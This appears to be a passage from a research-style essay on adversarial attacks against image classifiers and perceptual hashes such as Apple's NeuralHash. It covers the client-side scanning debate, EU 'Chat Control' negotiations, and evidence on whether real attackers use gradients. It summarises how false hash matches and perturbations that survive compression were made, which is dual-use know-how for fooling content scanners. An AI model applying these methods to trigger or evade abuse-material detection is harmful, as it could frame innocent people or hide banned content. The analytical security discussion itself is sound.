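Each figure comes from at most 102 pictures, so small differences mean little. The crudest attack survived printing and photographing most often, and the one aimed at a chosen label survived least often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which this process is more likely to destroy. The figures also overstate how well the targeted attack survived, because they include pictures that kept any wrong label, even if they lost the chosen one.

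High confidence before printing didn't reliably help the attacks survive printing. When the researchers used only pictures that Inception v3 misclassified with at least 80% confidence, BIM's destruction rate at ε = 16 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, although FGSM's fell to 5.1%.

These attacks did not account for the printer or camera. An attacker who knows what processing to expect can include it in the attack, for example with EOT. Pintor and colleagues broke a defence based on JPEG compression, so ordinary compression shouldn't count as protection against an informed attacker.

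An attack's strength also depends on whether the picture is altered before or after compression. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, attacked pictures that were already compressed. On CIFAR-100, FGSM left a ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed pictures and 8.5% on compressed ones. They argue that compression moves a picture closer to the decision boundary by discarding information. Compression alone can also lower accuracy, so the attack may not account for the whole gap. Someone who uploads a file has to alter it before the service compresses it, which makes the attack harder. A test should alter and compress pictures in the same order as the real system.

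### How a scanner recognises a picture

Many online services check uploads for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content or spam. Abelson and colleagues describe two methods for pictures. One is a classifier trained on banned and harmless examples, which can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. The other is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint meant to stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the picture. The service compares each picture's hash with a list of hashes of known banned pictures. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintain these lists, so services don't have to store the banned pictures.

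A cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that a file is intact, wouldn't work for this purpose, because changing a single pixel gives a completely different value. A perceptual hash has to stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

Apple's NeuralHash is a well-studied example. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, explain how it works:

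1. The software resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, which gives 388,800 colour values.
2. A neural network with 1.8 million weights reduces these values to 128 numbers that describe what the picture looks like.
3. A fixed matrix turns the 128 numbers into 96 weighted sums.
4. Each positive sum becomes a 1 and each negative sum becomes a 0, which gives a hash of 96 bits.

Each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a boundary the picture lies on. This allows about 8 × 10²⁸ hashes, whereas an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible decisions. Abelson and colleagues nevertheless show two pairs of different ImageNet pictures with equal hashes. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, which form about 98 trillion pairs, would almost certainly contain no match. The bits don't behave this way because the hash is designed to give similar pictures similar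 values.

Systems also differ in what they count as a match. NeuralHash requires two hashes to be equal, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts hashes that are numerically close. Accepting close hashes helps a system match images after ordinary editing, but it also makes false matches more likely. If a 96-bit system accepted up to two differing bits, 4,657 hashes would match each entry on the list instead of one.

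### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

Abelson and colleagues wrote their report against client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone or computer checks files before the device encrypts them. They published it in 2021, and a journal version followed in 2024. Part of their case concerns classifiers and false alarms, and it rests on four claims:

1. It is easy to create two files for which a model gives the same decision.
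2. Researchers have developed many algorithms for doing so, and software toolkits do much of the work.
3. Many students of computer science and engineering have used these tools.
4. When the scanner's results are available on the device, an attacker can test it repeatedly and may even extract the model.

They conclude that an attacker could alter harmless pictures to set off the scanner.

This conclusion requires a harmless picture that receives the decision "banned", not just two files that share a decision. The results of targeted attacks and feature matching support the claim that an attacker can make such a picture if they have the weights of an undefended classifier.

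There is also some evidence from commercial services. *MIRAGE* (2026) alters people's photographs so that the moderation in AI image editors wrongly refuses to edit them, which is what the photographs' owners want. In a test on 48 pictures, the protection survived most ordinary processing, including JPEG compression, resizing and a simulated screenshot. The protection's lowest success rate was 72%, for GPT-Image after a crop like those in social media previews.

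Abelson and colleagues cite the CleverHans technical report for the toolkits but give no figures for how many students have used such tools. Their claim about student use is plausible, and it matters less now that an AI agent can run the same tools for someone who has never taken a course.

An attacker's access to the scanner matters most, because query limits and monitoring don't work on a scanner that the attacker can run offline. If the attacker also extracts the model, targeted attacks become far easier.

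### False matches in NeuralHash

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check pictures against a list of known abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. A version of NeuralHash, the image-matching algorithm for this check, was already in iOS 14. According to Abelson and colleagues, outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer it. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made several false matches and released a toolkit for making more.

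Cryptographers call these matches second preimages. The attacker is given a picture and must find a different one with the same hash, which is generally harder than finding any two pictures that match. The episode therefore supports the stronger claim that the argument depends on, at least for this hash.

Struppek and colleagues then tested the extracted model, using the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the list of banned pictures. They tried to alter 10,000 ImageNet pictures so that each matched one of these hashes, and succeeded with 90.81% of them after an average of about 1,190 gradient steps. Many of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

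The 90.81% success rate applies only to matching some entry on a long list, because the researchers chose the entry whose hash was already closest to each picture's. Matching a particular entry could be harder. The changes to the pictures were also large, with the largest change to a colour value in each picture averaging 0.31. That is at least 40 of 255 levels, or about ten times the usual limit in laboratory tests on ImageNet. The researchers stopped each run as soon as the hashes matched, and they think tuning could improve both the success rate and the pictures' appearance.

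An attacker also needs to know a hash on the real list, and Apple planned to put that list on phones only in encrypted form. Anyone who has listed material could compute its hashes, although possessing it is a serious crime. An organisation that controls the list would already have the hashes. Struppek and colleagues worry in particular that a government could circulate altered political pictures and use the matches to identify the people who saved them.

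They also found that a hash contains some information about what its picture shows. A small network given only the 96-bit hash predicted the correct ImageNet class 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With 85 broader categories, it was correct 8.76% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for guessing. A single hash reveals little, but many hashes from the same person could suggest what kinds of pictures that person keeps.

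### The replies

In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Ian Levy of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, accept that false matches are fairly easy to make. They treat these matches as ordinary false positives, which any image classification method produces, and ask what an attacker would gain from them. In their view, someone grooming a child has no use for a harmless picture that sets off an alarm, and an attacker trying to get an innocent person investigated would have to get past several independent checks before a report reached the police.

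Their figures show that much of this filtering already happens. In 2021, NCMEC received 29.4 million reports worldwide. The UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 of those reports and referred 20,038, or about one in five, to local police forces. The figures don't measure how well reviewers handle deliberate false matches, but a reviewer can dismiss a match after seeing that the image is harmless, such as a picture of a garden.

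Human review is a good safeguard against someone being arrested over a single altered picture, but it works less well against flooding because somebody still has to look at every alarm. Abelson and colleagues point out that if one message in a thousand raised a false alarm on services that carry billions a day, reviewers would have millions to assess. Review also exposes wrongly flagged private pictures to strangers.

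Apple's design relied on three safeguards: a minimum number of matches before anyone could inspect an account, a second hash computed on its servers, and human review. The minimum protects much better against accidents than against an attacker. If one harmless picture in a million matches by chance, an account with 10,000 pictures has about a 1% chance of even one false match and a negligible chance of 30. But an attacker who can make one false match can make 30 and send them all to the account's owner.

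The second hash is a stronger obstacle if Apple keeps it secret, because the attacker can't compute its gradient. Abelson and colleagues cite research in which altered pictures avoided detection by several perceptual hashes, so scanners can miss known material. Causing a false match is harder, because the picture has to produce a particular value on each hash, and targeted attacks of this kind transfer least reliably. Struppek and colleagues tested only the hash on the device, so their 90.81% doesn't measure how often a picture would have passed Apple's whole process.

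Apple never used that process. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to a December 2022 post about Apple abandoning the plan. Critics had also objected to the loss of privacy and the risk that governments would expand the list, so we can't conclude that Apple dropped the plan because of false matches alone.

### Scanning law at the end of 2026

In the European Union, the dispute has moved from Apple's plan to a proposed law that opponents call Chat Control. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. Negotiators have since provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), though the final text could differ.

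Regulation 2026/1881 lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) gives Outlook, Gmail and Instagram as examples of services that can do this. The regulation doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The permanent rules are still under negotiation. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks ended around the start of October without agreement on private chats. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known material, new material and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users, with approval in advance. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks is scheduled for 8 December. Before the ambassadors' meeting,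 nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a campaigner against the law.

The outcome affects which attacks matter. A service can find known pictures with a perceptual hash, but it needs a classifier to find new ones. An attacker can set off a classifier with any picture it misclassifies as banned material, without needing a hash from the list. Excluding encrypted messages removes the main reason for putting the scanner on people's phones. If the scanner stays on a company's servers, outsiders face query limits and don't have the model's weights, so the access claim in *Bugs in our Pockets* mostly no longer applies.

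### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

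Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake copies of well-known websites. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples. In slides for a 2023 conference, they report that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group they examined more closely, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, appears to describe the same case. It lists 25 uses of a different style for the company name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. The visual model missed these pages, but other parts of the system still identified them as phishing.

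The sample may leave out the most relevant attackers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind. It blocks a page if it is confident the page imitates a known brand, passes the page if its confidence is low, and sends cases in between to human reviewers. A gradient attack can push a page far past the classifier's decision boundary, so a successful one might never reach the reviewers. Finding no gradient attacks among the uncertain pages is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

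Draganovic and colleagues also showed real phishing pages from such a queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but some of those in the study fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. The pages only had to look plausible to someone who wasn't comparing them with the original, so they didn't need invisible perturbations.

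The system around a classifier makes gradient attacks less practical. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. The result depends on more than one layer and is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. Attackers can also use knowledge of the field instead of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise.

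Lists of real-world attacks need the same care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue, and from well-known papers, and notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, even when the target was a product in use. Such cases prove that an attack is possible but don't show that anyone would profit from it. The same applies to the examples in Laskov (2026), *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, such as using a flashlight to turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h one. These examples come from a survey of security research, so they are not evidence of crimes.

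More recent evidence is thin. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search of incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

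The false NeuralHash matches come closer to a real attack than most examples, because outsiders quickly broke software that Apple had already put on people's phones. But the outsiders were demonstrating a flaw in a system that Apple hadn't switched on, and nobody was falsely reported.

Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works, and some existing crimes fit that view. According to the 2024 version of Abelson and colleagues' report, people already harass journalists by sending them real abuse material and then reporting them to the authorities, which requires no altered pictures. Since these studies, however, AI agents have made gradient attacks easier, at least for attackers who have the target system's code, and putting a scanner on every phone would give attackers its code.
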